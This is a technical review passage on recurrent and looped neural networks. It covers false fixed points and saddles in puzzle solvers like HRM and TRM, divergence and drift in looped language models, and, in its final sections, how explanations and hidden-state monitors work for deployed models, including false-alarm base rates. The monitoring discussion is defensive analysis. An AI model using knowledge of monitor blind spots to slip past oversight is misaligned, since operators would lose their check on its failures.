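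Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the gradient more directly with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one two-layer network in place of HRM's two modules. TRM passes the training signal back through a full round of updates, though still not from one supervised step to the next. It solved 87.4 percent of Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 56.5 percent for the same network trained with the one-step gradient. The experiment measured accuracy on hard puzzles, so it doesn't show whether the full gradient alone would have kept easy puzzles stable.

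### Four kinds of trajectory

HRM's second fault appears on hard puzzles. The error on a single puzzle drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches zero. Averaging over the test set hides this pattern, because the average error falls smoothly from segment to segment, as if the model were gradually improving each answer. If 16 puzzles each jumped from wrong to right at a different segment, for example, their average error would decline in a straight line.

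Ren and Liu projected the hidden states onto their top two principal components and described four kinds of run.

| Kind | Hidden state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | settles within a few segments | correct |
| Non-trivial success | lingers in one place, then leaps away | wrong for a long time, then correct |
| Trivial failure | wanders or oscillates | wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | settles | wrong |

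They attribute both non-trivial kinds to false fixed points, the counterpart of the spurious attractors in the flip-flop network.

For one puzzle of the second kind, they mapped the region around the true and false points by starting the model from many places on the two-component plane. They drew an arrow for the first update from each place and recorded how long the model took to reach the solution. It got there within one or two segments when it started nearer the true point, but when it started nearer the false point, it stayed there for a varying number of segments or never left. A clear line separated the two regions.

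The map is persuasive, but in some of these runs the misleading point cannot be an attractor. The puzzle stays fixed during a run and the update is deterministic, so a state in a true attractor's basin can never escape. A run that stalls and then jumps to the solution must have been near something weaker, such as a saddle or a slow point. Only the runs that never escape could have reached a false attractor.

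Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied other looped solvers in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* and attributed the delays to saddles. In Sudoku, states near these saddles produced almost correct grids with repeated digits. On hard puzzles, the time to reach the solution varied with the starting state in a fractal pattern, so a tiny change in that state could make a run far longer. A coarse map could easily make a fractal boundary look smooth.

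The map is also limited to a plane. HRM's high-level state has 512 numbers for each cell, more than 41,000 in all, and each arrow shows only two components of the state's motion. Confirming that the point is an attractor would require measuring the motion of the full state.

### Counting conflicts

Ren and Liu suggest that false fixed points are grids in which small corrections make things worse. They score a grid by its repeated digits:

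$$E(\hat y) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\max(0,\; n_{u,d}-1)$$

Here $u$ runs over the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and $n_{u,d}$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. The score is zero if and only if the grid obeys the rules of Sudoku.

Swapping a 5 and a 7 that lie in the same row and the same box of a correct grid leaves every digit appearing once in that row and box, but each of the two columns now has a repeated digit, so $E = 2$. Restoring only the 5 repairs its column but puts two 5s in the row and two in the box, which raises $E$ to 3. Restoring the 7 as well brings $E$ to 0. A solver that changed one cell at a time and accepted only changes that lowered $E$ would therefore never undo the swap this way.

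On the plane around the true and false points, the false point was a shallow local minimum of $E$. Along the line from there to the true point, $E$ rose slightly, then fell to zero. This fits the explanation, but Ren and Liu consider it premature to claim that HRM minimises such a score.

A later experiment gives the idea little support. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained probes on HRM's state to detect whether a cell broke the row, column or box rule, with about 88 percent accuracy. Removing the directions the probes used harmed the model no more than removing random ones. The state contains information about conflicts, but they found no sign that HRM uses it in that form.

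The score also does not count changed clues. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows a run of TRM that settled on a legal grid in which it had changed one of the given digits. That grid has $E = 0$ but is wrong, so an engineer who uses conflicts to detect false fixed points should also check that the clues are intact.

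### From 55.0 to 96.9 percent

If HRM gets trapped because of where it starts, it might succeed from a different starting point. Ren and Liu found no reliable way to change the starting point by adding noise to the hidden state, so they changed the input and the weights instead.

Relabelling permutes the digits, for example turning every 1 into a 4, and reverses the permutation in the answer. The puzzle is logically the same, but HRM has a separate learned vector for each digit and processes it as a new puzzle. They made nine relabelled versions of each puzzle. The other method, which they call model bootstrapping, uses ten saved copies of the model from the second half of training, about 1,000 training steps apart. HRM has a small readout that decides when to stop. They discarded every run that had not stopped by the last segment and took the majority answer from the rest.

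The table shows the percentage of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved. Ren and Liu call the full combination Augmented HRM.

| Added at test time | Original training data | Easier puzzles mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

Only the first row compares single runs. The others use about ten runs or more per puzzle and a vote, which tends to help any model whose errors vary from run to run. Discarding unfinished runs makes the vote more effective. If the model solved 40 percent of a puzzle's versions and never stopped on the rest, a vote over ten independent attempts would fail only if all ten did, which has a probability of 0.6 percent. The result is the same whether the failed runs were stuck at a false fixed point or wandering, so we can't tell from the higher scores which of these caused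 the failures.

In Maze-Hard, the model has to find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 grid. Ren and Liu report that false attractors are rare there and that most failures come from the first fault, a state that does not settle. Even so, voting among ten saved copies of the model raised accuracy from 74.5 to 92.1 percent, a much larger gain than on Sudoku. Swapping the start and the finish, the maze equivalent of relabelling, raised it only to 76.7 percent, and the two methods together reached 93.3 percent. Since voting among copies helped more on mazes, where false attractors are rare, its gains are poor evidence that false attractors were the obstacle.

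The diagnosis of the maze failures is uncertain. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that a maze in this dataset may have several shortest paths but only one labelled answer. A state that moved between two shortest paths could therefore look unstable.

Following individual puzzles could distinguish the two accounts. For each puzzle the network solved only after relabelling, an engineer could check whether the original run had settled at a false fixed point and whether the successful run avoided the corresponding point. If relabelling helped just as often when the original run had wandered without settling, ordinary ensembling would be the simpler explanation.

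### Tests on the full hidden state

Shi and colleagues made several of the missing measurements on TRM. They first let it run for much longer, and over 6,400 steps its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 86.0 to 98.1 percent. Most of the failures at the standard length were therefore unfinished runs, as the saddle explanation predicts. On mazes, the longer runs found no additional solutions. Accuracy fell from 91.6 to 85.1 percent when the model had to choose among its own successive answers.

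They then examined 4,320 Sudoku puzzles that one trained TRM still could not solve after extended runs. Using the full state, they classed 239 (under 6 percent) as staying near a false fixed point, while 4,073 kept moving irregularly.

The median size of the largest eigenvalue at the 239 resting states was 0.92, and none exceeded 1. The eigenvalue estimates had converged for only 128 of these states, so the evidence of stability is firm for about half. Adding random noise to the resting states, even noise as large as the state itself, never produced a correct grid within 64 further steps. Failures in which the state kept moving were almost as persistent. With the largest noise, 0.13 percent of their runs ended at a valid answer.

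On selected failures, adding noise after only two steps was much less effective than adding it at the start. Late corrections also failed in the one-neuron memory. Pushes calculated from the correct answer could rescue some failures that random noise could not, so the direction of the push also matters.

The most direct test of the diagnosis changed the update but not the state. Shi and colleagues took a state that had settled at a wrong answer and added a tentative digit to the puzzle as though it were a clue. One step had previously changed the state by about two parts in ten million. With the added digit, one step changed it by 22 percent, and the state then moved to a correct fixed point. Restarting the solver with the same extra digit led to the same fixed point.

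They also explain why this can work. In small models trained on 4 × 4 Sudoku, they give a computer-assisted proof that gradually changing the input can remove a false attractor through a fold bifurcation, the same kind of event that destroyed the one-neuron memory.

A search using such tentative digits and equivalent versions of the puzzle solved 99.7 percent of Sudoku-Extreme without a checker to pick out correct answers. Part of this work is also relevant to relabelling. On a sample of puzzles, adding equivalent versions raised the share for which TRM found a valid answer from 87.85 to 98.83 percent, with about three times the computation. A checker accepted any valid grid, so there was no vote. Running TRM longer on the original puzzles, with a similar amount of computation, solved about 96 percent. At least in TRM, the benefit of restating the puzzle therefore does not come only from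 the extra computation.

### Does HRM guess?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons, meaning that it settles at the first fixed point it reaches, right or wrong, and has no strategy for searching further. The guesses are not random, because a run involves no chance. As evidence, they point to the long plateaus followed by sudden success, and to the benefit of repeated attempts.

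The benefit of repeated attempts is weak evidence for this, because a careful solver who makes occasional slips would also do better with ten tries and a vote. The plateaus are stronger evidence, but the state could still be changing in useful ways while the output error is flat. Support for the correct digits may grow relative to the alternatives for many segments before the readout changes. Wang and colleagues had instead formed the impression from the intermediate grids that HRM tries possibilities and backtracks from dead ends.

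Rodrigues and Kang conclude the opposite, that HRM refines a solution step by step. When they froze the high-level state from an early segment onwards, the share of correct cells fell by 9.1 percentage points, and freezing it later caused a smaller drop. Moving a state from a later segment into an earlier one slightly improved accuracy. But these results are averages over many puzzles, and puzzles solved suddenly at different segments would produce the same averages as puzzles solved gradually.

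A fairer test would nudge the state at different points along a plateau and count how many more segments the model needs. That number would be smaller after later nudges if the model were making hidden progress, but would not depend on the timing if it were trying one unrelated candidate after another.

Ge and colleagues offer a third description, comparing HRM's training to that of diffusion models, which learn to turn noisy images into clean ones, and particularly to versions that do so in very few steps. A well-trained HRM sometimes solved a hard Sudoku in two to four steps. On this view, sudden jumps are expected because HRM is trained to produce the complete solution in every segment. Many runs do look like guessing, but the evidence doesn't establish that guessing is the mechanism.

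### Training the state to settle

Later models try to make the assumption behind the one-step gradient true. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, trained a looped transformer that stops when its state has nearly stopped changing. They rescaled the block's internal connections to keep the state bounded over many loops, and they damped each update:

$$h_{i+1} = \eta\,F(h_i, x) + (1-\eta)\,h_i$$

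The damping factor $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when the state stops getting closer to rest. Damping does not move the fixed points, but it can stop oscillation. If an eigenvalue is −1.05, each step overshoots the fixed point slightly more than the last. With $\eta = 0.5$, the eigenvalue becomes $0.5 \times (-1.05) + 0.5 = -0.025$, and the oscillation dies out almost at once.

The model solved 94.2 percent of Sudoku-Extreme and 87.0 percent of Maze-Hard, compared with 74.7 and 85.3 percent for a TRM of the same size that used attention. Testing the new model on grids with one empty cell would show whether it also lacks HRM's first fault.

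Damping cannot remove false attractors. They stay in the same place and remain stable, because averaging 1 with an eigenvalue of magnitude below 1 gives a result whose magnitude is also below 1. The stopping rule doesn't help either, since a state that has settled on a wrong grid satisfies it. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports that a related model still settles on a stable wrong grid for a few Sudoku puzzles, and proposes restarting runs whose answers break the rules.

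Another option is to make the update contract so strongly that only one fixed point can exist, but that point may not solve the puzzle. The model in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) has a setting that controls how strongly each step pulls the state towards the input. At the trained value of 0.47, the undamped update reached an attracting fixed point on 91 percent of puzzles. Above 0.7, it quickly reached the same fixed point from every start, but that point was no longer a solution.

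*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) aims to make the stable fixed points coincide with valid solutions. Its model combines long runs from several random starting states and solves over 99 percent of Sudoku-Extreme. Lai and colleagues saw such an arrangement develop in a small looped transformer trained to solve systems of equations. Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong. About 150,000 steps in, the wrong ones lost their stability and became saddles, and the model began to find correct solutions. Some false attractors may therefore be a sign of unfinished training. An engineer could check this by repeating the fixed-point search on later checkpoints.

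## Looped language models: divergence, drift and harmless cycles

A Sudoku solver is finished when the grid is correct, so its hidden state should then stop changing. How a looped language model's state should behave is less clear. It may grow without limit (divergence), keep moving slowly (drift) or repeat a cycle of states. From the output alone, a user may notice only that extra loops did not improve the answer.

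### What extra loops should add

In many looped language models, the layers before the loop turn the text into a representation $e$, which the repeated block receives at every loop. Because of this input injection, the state does not have to preserve the text by itself. Extra loops make the network deeper without adding parameters. A *Parcae* model with 770 million parameters and eight loops scored 25.1 on Core, a collection of language benchmarks, while an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 25.5.

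Training usually varies the number of loops around a chosen mean. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), for example, adapts pretrained models to looping with mean depths of 4, 8 and 32. An operator might hope that a hard question will benefit from more loops than that. *Parcae* finds that the loss after $T$ loops follows

$$L(T) = L_\infty + Z\,e^{-zT/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean depth in training and the other constants come from fitting the curve. The gains level off near $\mu$. A model trained with a mean of 12 loops needs three times as many loops as one trained with a mean of 4 to complete the same fraction of its improvement. In a healthy model, then, loops beyond the trained depth add little, but they do no harm.

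### Fifty loops with a single number

Suppose that the state is one number, starting at 0, and that each loop multiplies it by $a$ and adds an input of 1.

| Factor $a$ | State after 8 loops | After 50 | After 100 | Share of an initial error left after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.7 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 8% |
| 1 | 8 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 1.05 | 9.5 | 209 | 2,610 | 1,147% |

With a factor of 0.95, the state approaches 20 and early errors fade. With a factor of 1, the state moves by the same amount on every loop, and with 1.05, each step is larger than the last. After eight loops the three states are still quite close, so a test at that depth would probably not distinguish them.

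### Divergence

*Parcae* writes the update of a looped transformer in a form that resembles this example:

$$h_{i+1} = A h_i + B e + R(h_i, e)$$

$A$ carries the old state forward, $B$ brings in the input, and $R$ is everything else the layers compute. Dropping $R$ leaves a linear system, which is stable if all the eigenvalues of $A$ have magnitude less than 1. If the model adds the input to the state, $A$ is the identity matrix and every eigenvalue is 1. If it concatenates them and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, $A$ is the half of that matrix that acts on the state, and nothing limits its eigenvalues.

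The fix is to make $A$ diagonal and give each diagonal entry the form $e^{-\Delta \exp(\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\Delta$ is a positive step size. Each of these entries then lies between 0 and 1, whatever the value of $\alpha$. With $\Delta = 1$, $\alpha = 0$ gives 0.37 and $\alpha = -3$ gives 0.95. Mamba keeps its decay below 1 in much the same way.

Among runs without this constraint, those that diverged had learned a largest eigenvalue of 1 or more, while those that converged had stayed below 1. The large eigenvalue could be a symptom of divergence rather than its cause. There is much better evidence that it is a cause, because a 140-million-parameter model that had diverged in training trained successfully once $A$ was constrained. The constraint also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. The unconstrained model converged only at the lowest of five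 rates, while *Parcae* converged at all five. Larger runs still had loss spikes after about 170,000 steps, which normalising $e$ prevented.

The linear analysis gives a warning rather than a verdict, because $R$ also depends on the state. If the layers subtract 5 percent of the state at every loop, a factor of 1 effectively becomes 0.95. Nor does concatenation have to be unstable. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found largest eigenvalues between 0.24 and 0.52 in four trained models that use it. (For one of them, Huginn, the linear analysis does not strictly apply, because the model normalises its state.)

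Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, observed divergence during training. They ran a six-layer block for 6, 9 and 12 loops and tracked the first 2,000 training steps. The loss was higher with 9 loops than with 6. With 12, the loss plateaued at a high level while the norm of the state kept growing, a growth they call residual explosion. The gradient also oscillated strongly early in training. They suggest this happens because gradient contributions from every loop accumulate in the shared weights.

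The failure can be abrupt in their larger models, which have 318 million parameters. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a separate model trained for each number of loops.

| Model | 3 loops | 6 loops | 9 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain looped transformer | 43.1 | 51.4 | 3,871.5 |
| Input added at every loop | 40.5 | 39.6 | 43.4 |
| Fully looped transformer | 40.5 | 39.5 | 39.4 |

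The linear analysis cannot explain the difference between the first two rows, since $A$ is the identity in both, so the effect of the input on the other layers evidently matters too. Failure does not start at a fixed number of loops either. A smaller variant failed at 6 loops, but a separately trained copy worked at 9.

Fu and colleagues treat both instabilities as possible causes of the collapse, and note that their diagnostic runs used different configurations from the 9-loop model that failed. Repeated amplification also appears to be only part of the explanation, because their main plots show the norm after the first loop, when the block has acted only once. The growth of this norm over training must therefore come from changes in the weights, although the growth was more pronounced in later loops.

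Their fully looped transformer gives the previous loop's output to every layer as the attention query. Each layer uses this old state to help choose which current information to read, but does not add it directly to the new state. A version that did add it directly had a smaller norm but still collapsed. The full design trained stably with up to 12 loops. But the performance of a model trained with 9 loops dropped sharply when they ran it with 12, so stable training does not make extra loops safe at run time.

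### Drift beyond the trained depth

Blayney and colleagues ran four language models for 128 loops and measured how far the state at each loop was from its final position. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to looping came close to their final positions within a few loops. The state of Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model without input injection, kept moving, and its layers began to distribute attention differently than at the trained depth. Earlier studies had found that extra loops made Ouro worse, while Huginn stayed the same or improved.

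The four models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show that the drift causes the damage. Blayney and colleagues therefore took a 140-million-parameter Parcae model and replaced $A$ with a single number. They trained versions with values from 0.25 to 1, using 8 loops on average and never more than 16. At 0.25, perplexity and attention stayed steady well past 16 loops, while at 1, perplexity rose and attention changed. This is strong evidence that $A$ matters, because the rest of the setup was nearly identical. However, the state at 1 also kept growing, so the experiment does not show whether a state that drifts without growing would cause the same harm.

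Drift is easy to mistake for convergence. In the one-number example with a factor of 1, the state moves by the same amount every loop, but after the first 50 or so loops that amount is less than 2 percent of the state's size, so any test based on relative change would eventually pass. Blayney and colleagues saw the same false convergence in untrained models without input injection, where the state grew so large that each loop barely changed its direction.

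The choice of test may also explain a disagreement about Huginn. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token as converged once its relative change stays below 2 percent, and finds that tokens converge at different depths, with later tokens sometimes converging before earlier ones. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) examined 2,585 tokens from seven kinds of task and found that none settled. Both results could be right, because a state that moved just under 2 percent per step in one direction would count as converged, yet travel about its own length in 50 steps.

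*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* also proposes a repair, which is to train a small add-on to the looped block that pulls the states from loops 16 to 128 towards the original model's state at loop 8. This training requires no correct answers. It makes deep runs safer, but a model whose later states all resemble its eighth has little to gain from running longer. That may be acceptable for Huginn, since the paper finds that extra loops bring it almost no benefit.

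### Source-centred updates

Input injection can itself push the state. In *Looped Transformers with Source-Centered State Evolution*, Kim, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) choose a reference state, or anchor, for each input and measure how far one update moves a state that starts there. In the one-number example with a factor of 0.95, a state starting at an anchor of 5 would move to 5.75, a push of 0.75, while one starting at an anchor of 20 would not move. The push therefore depends as much on the choice of anchor as on the model, and Kim and colleagues show that it can harm, help or have no effect on the task.

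Their design removes the push. It computes the anchor $h^*$ once and then updates only the deviation from it, $d_i = h_i - h^*$:

$$d_{i+1} = d_i + s\,G(d_i), \qquad G(0) = 0$$

where $G$ is the shared block and $s$ sets the size of the step. The input still affects the result through the anchor and the starting state. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles, for models with 95.6 million parameters. Training used between one and eight loops.

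| Model | 8 loops | 24 loops | 48 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary looped transformer | 117.1 | 128.0 | 145.1 |
| Learned anchor, input still added at every loop | 98.6 | 109.8 | 128.7 |
| Source-centred | 96.9 | 107.6 | 125.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the improvement is small but consistent. Perplexity on this text still rises by 29 points between 8 and 48 loops, about as much as in the ordinary model, so drift remains a problem. The anchor is a fixed point, but the update carries the old deviation from it forward at full weight, so the state is not guaranteed to move towards the anchor. On another collection of web text, however, extra loops improved the source-centred models and harmed those that kept adding the input.

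One of their control experiments shows that a model can have a perfectly stable state and still perform much worse than the normal version. When they set the anchor equal to the starting state, the deviation was zero from the beginning and the state never moved. Perplexity in this smaller model was 294.4 at every depth, compared with 155.1 for the normal version at eight loops.

### Cycles inside a loop and between loops

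Some apparent cycles come only from recording the state too often. For example, a block might have two layers, where the first adds 3 and the second halves the result. If the state enters at 3, the first layer makes it 6 and the second returns it to 3. Recording after every layer gives 3, 6, 3, 6 and so on, but recording after every loop gives only 3, the block's ordinary attractor.

Blayney and colleagues found that, in all three models that settled, each layer in the loop reached its own fixed point, so the state followed a constant cycle through the layers. They also proved that attention patterns must settle as the state does. The layers continue to perform different functions, and each repeats its own function in every loop. An engineer can avoid mistaking this cycle for a fault by comparing the state after a given layer with the state after the same layer one loop later.

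Other cycles do persist from one loop to the next. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* studied them in puzzle solvers rather than language models. Near a solution, the state of the *Fixed-Point Reasoners* model flipped from side to side, while the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's moved in a slow spiral. Both motions died away more slowly than the rest of the state's movement and kept the rest from settling sooner. If an oscillation shrinks by 1 percent per step and drives a part of the state that would otherwise shrink by 10 percent, that part takes about 690 steps instead of 66 to fall to a thousandth of its original size.

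The researchers tested this by removing the oscillation once from states close to a solution, then letting the solver continue normally. The state settled earlier by about the predicted amount and the answer did not change, so the oscillation only caused delay at that stage.

The oscillation seems to be useful earlier in the run. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* halved the oscillating part of every update in its model from a chosen step onwards.

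| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation halved before the answer stabilised | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Equally strong reduction in another direction | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Oscillation halved after the answer stabilised | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

The same kind of motion is therefore probably useful at one time and unnecessary at another. The first interval is wide and overlaps the second, so the size of the early effect is uncertain.

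Their own model lets a token's state keep rotating in a particular way that, by design, cannot affect the answer, and its stopping rule ignores this rotation. On Sudoku it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for the model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, and 99.9 percent of the answers it stopped on were correct, compared with 91.1 percent. On mazes with a single solution it was slightly slower than the *Fixed-Point Reasoners* model, stopping after 42 steps compared with 36.

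### When a fixed point is the wrong target

For a puzzle, an extra loop should leave a correct answer alone. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, chose a task in which a state that settles has failed. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change together:

$$c_j' = c_{j-1} \oplus (c_j \lor c_{j+1})$$

A cell's new value is 1 if exactly one of these conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. The row 00100 becomes 01110 and then 11001. The model had to advance a row of 64 cells by one step per loop. Training used 1 to 12 loops, and testing used many more.

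The plain looped transformer stopped producing reliable rows somewhere between loops 18 and 31. Adding the original row at every loop did not help, which makes sense because the next row depends on the current row, not the first. When the carried state was instead multiplied by 0.9 at each loop, 99.6 percent of rows were exactly right at loop 60. Small errors shrank by almost 10 percent per loop, nearly all because of the 0.9 factor, while the rows kept changing.

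This task requires errors to shrink without the state coming to rest. Training that explicitly pushes the whole state towards a fixed point conflicts with this, but Parcae's constraint on $A$ does not, because it limits only how much old state carries over, and the rest of the block can keep the state moving.

Decay is a problem when the model has to use information from earlier steps. In a second task, models ran the automaton for up to 20 steps and then had to reproduce an earlier row.

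| How the state carries over | Correct rows at loop 60 (%) | Earlier rows recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 0.0 | 53.8 |
| Multiplied by 0.9 | 99.6 | 53.7 |
| Input-dependent gate | 0.0 | 70.5 |
| Gate and a factor of 0.9 | 41.3 | 53.0 |
| LSTM-style memory cell (LSTM-UT) | 99.7 | 67.6 |

A fixed decay shrinks errors and useful content alike. A gate can keep some content longer, but the gated model without decay could not continue the automaton. Only the LSTM-style cell, whose decay depends on the input, did well on both tasks.

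Kavuncu and Hafez caution that these results come from small models and a deterministic automaton. They also tried LSTM-UT as a language model, but compared only its perplexity and training cost. Whether a language model's state should settle probably depends on how the model uses its loops. Settling is sensible if the loops refine a single prediction, but if each loop carries out one step of a longer calculation, the state has to keep changing until the calculation is done. Blayney and colleagues say it is still unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

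### Deciding whether a motion is a fault

The best starting point is what the output should do after one more loop. A finished Sudoku should stay the same, while a Rule 30 row should change in a known way. In a language model, the best prediction for a given text does not depend on the number of loops, so a rise in perplexity beyond the trained depth is a fault even if the state looks stable. A state that keeps changing while the predictions stay good may not be a fault, although it wastes computation if the stopping rule waits for the state to settle.

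A model can produce a correct output from a damaged state and still fail at a later loop. Kavuncu and Hafez disturbed the states of their automaton models and found that, in nearly every model, at least 99.6 percent still gave the correct row immediately afterwards. Depending on the model, between 56 and 100 percent of those runs went wrong at a later loop. The readout still decoded the damaged state correctly, but the next update did not process it correctly. Engineers should therefore run the model for several more loops before deciding that a change in its state is harmless.

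If the output gets worse, the next step is to remove the suspected motion and see whether the output recovers. For Ouro, this would mean finding the direction in which the state drifts after the trained number of loops and cancelling movement only in that direction. A change of the same size in a random direction would serve as a control. If only cancelling the drift kept perplexity from rising, the drift would be the likely cause. If neither change did, the drift might be a side effect of some other fault.

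## Explanations for debugging and explanations for deployed systems

An engineer who suspects that drift is harming a looped model can cancel the drift, rerun the same text and compare the results. Nobody can do this for every input once the model is answering users. An explanation can therefore be useful for debugging but a poor basis for supervising a deployed model.

A debugging explanation is a hypothesis about why a model failed, which an engineer can test and discard. A deployed explanation accompanies a model in use. It may give a loan applicant the reasons for a refusal, or it may be a monitor, a check that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm. In either case, it has to hold for inputs nobody has inspected.

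| | Debugging | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | an engineer who can change the model | an operator, an affected person or another program |
| When | after a failure, over hours or days | during the run, often before the next token |
| Access | the weights, the training data, the whole run and any number of reruns | the current run up to the present step |
| Affordable cost | thousands of extra runs for one failure | a small addition to every run |
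| Cost of an error | a wasted experiment | a blocked user or a missed failure |

Many methods that work in debugging take too much computation to run on every input to a deployed system. Mapping the flip-flop network's basins took 1,728 runs per attractor, which is reasonable only for investigating a single puzzling mistake. A linear probe takes far less computation because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

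### Who uses explanations in practice

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. Most explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models or audit them before release. The users were engineers in five of the eight deployments the paper lists, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three.

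The interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. Explanations often disagreed with the judgement of experts in the field, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in its data. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited, and others could leak private information. An engineer can learn from an explanation that exposes a coincidental pattern, but a rejected applicant may reasonably take it as a justification.

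The sample was small, and most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to one non-profit, the Partnership on AI. The study also covered only local explanations, which explain a single prediction. Fixed points and extracted machines are global explanations, which describe a whole network, and none of the interviewees had deployed explanations of this kind.

Even engineers can put too much trust in an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For one fault, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the explanation. Only four participants noticed this problem. One participant saw the spike, could not explain it and decided that it made sense. On average,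 participants found 2.5 of the six issues in the study, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real explanations, and the rest saw versions with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged versions lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for deployment. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready.

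Both groups saw the same model, which was about 90 percent accurate, so some respondents may have sensibly relied on its accuracy. They also had nothing to lose by approving it. These conditions make the result less damning, but an explanation cannot act as a safeguard if scrambling it doesn't change the decision. The models in this study used tabular data, so the result may not apply to hidden-state plots, although those are probably harder to read.

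The evidence from recurrent networks is more encouraging. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built DeepSeer, a tool that sorts a network's hidden states into 40 groups, shows common phrases for each group and displays the network's provisional answer after every word. They asked 28 graduate students to explain five mistakes by a GRU text classifier. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction and gives each word an importance score.

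| Average per participant | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes explained reasonably, out of 5 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed | 0.9 | 3.5 |

Both groups took about nine minutes. One DeepSeer user noticed that the word "football" had correctly moved a news story towards sport, but that "UK" then moved it into a world news group, where it stayed. LIME cannot show this sequence because it scores each word separately.

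However, the researchers had worked out the "correct" explanations partly by inspecting the hidden states, and this favours a tool that displays them. The participants also did not repair the classifiers, so the study does not show whether their explanations would have led to better models. A stronger test would have each group propose new training data, retrain the network on it and count the mistakes that disappear.

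### A detector that is right 99 percent of the time

Suppose an engineer finds a pattern in the hidden state that appears in 99 percent of failed runs and 1 percent of successful ones. On a test set of 100 failures and 100 successes, an alarm based on this pattern catches 99 failures and raises one false alarm, so it looks ready to deploy.

Now suppose that the deployed model processes a million sequences, of which 100 are faulty. The alarm catches 99 of them, but it also goes off on 1 percent of the 999,900 healthy sequences, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 102 is real. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of sequences are faulty, the detector catches a fraction $d$ of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the healthy ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

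$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this formula to the same detector at different failure rates.

| Faulty sequences per million | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The second row resembles the case of the text classifiers that Wang and colleagues studied, which were wrong on 11 to 12 percent of test inputs. An alarm this accurate would be useful for those classifiers. The last row is more typical of a mature product with a rare fault.

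For half the alarms in the last row to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent. Showing that a detector's rate is below that, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, takes about 30,000 healthy sequences without a single false alarm. If the detector raises no false alarms on only 100 healthy sequences, its true rate could still be nearly 3 percent.

The same detector would still be excellent for debugging. An engineer using it would have to read about 102 sequences to find one failure, instead of about 10,000. The false alarms would take up some of the engineer's time, but a system that automatically blocked every flagged sequence would turn away 9,999 users who had done nothing wrong.

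### Why a correct diagnosis may not give a usable alarm

In debugging, an engineer starts with a known failure and looks for its cause inside the network. A monitor in a deployed system has to predict failure from an internal sign, which may also occur in runs that succeed.

The one-neuron memory shows the difference. At $w = 1$, an alarm set to go off when the changes in the memory's state began to grow would sound at step five, early enough for a correction to save the bit. But a legitimate pulse of $w = 3$, which is supposed to write a new bit, moves the state by 1.48 in a single step, so the alarm would also go off during intended writes. To avoid this, the monitor would need information about which changes the user intended, which the engineer examining a failed run already has.

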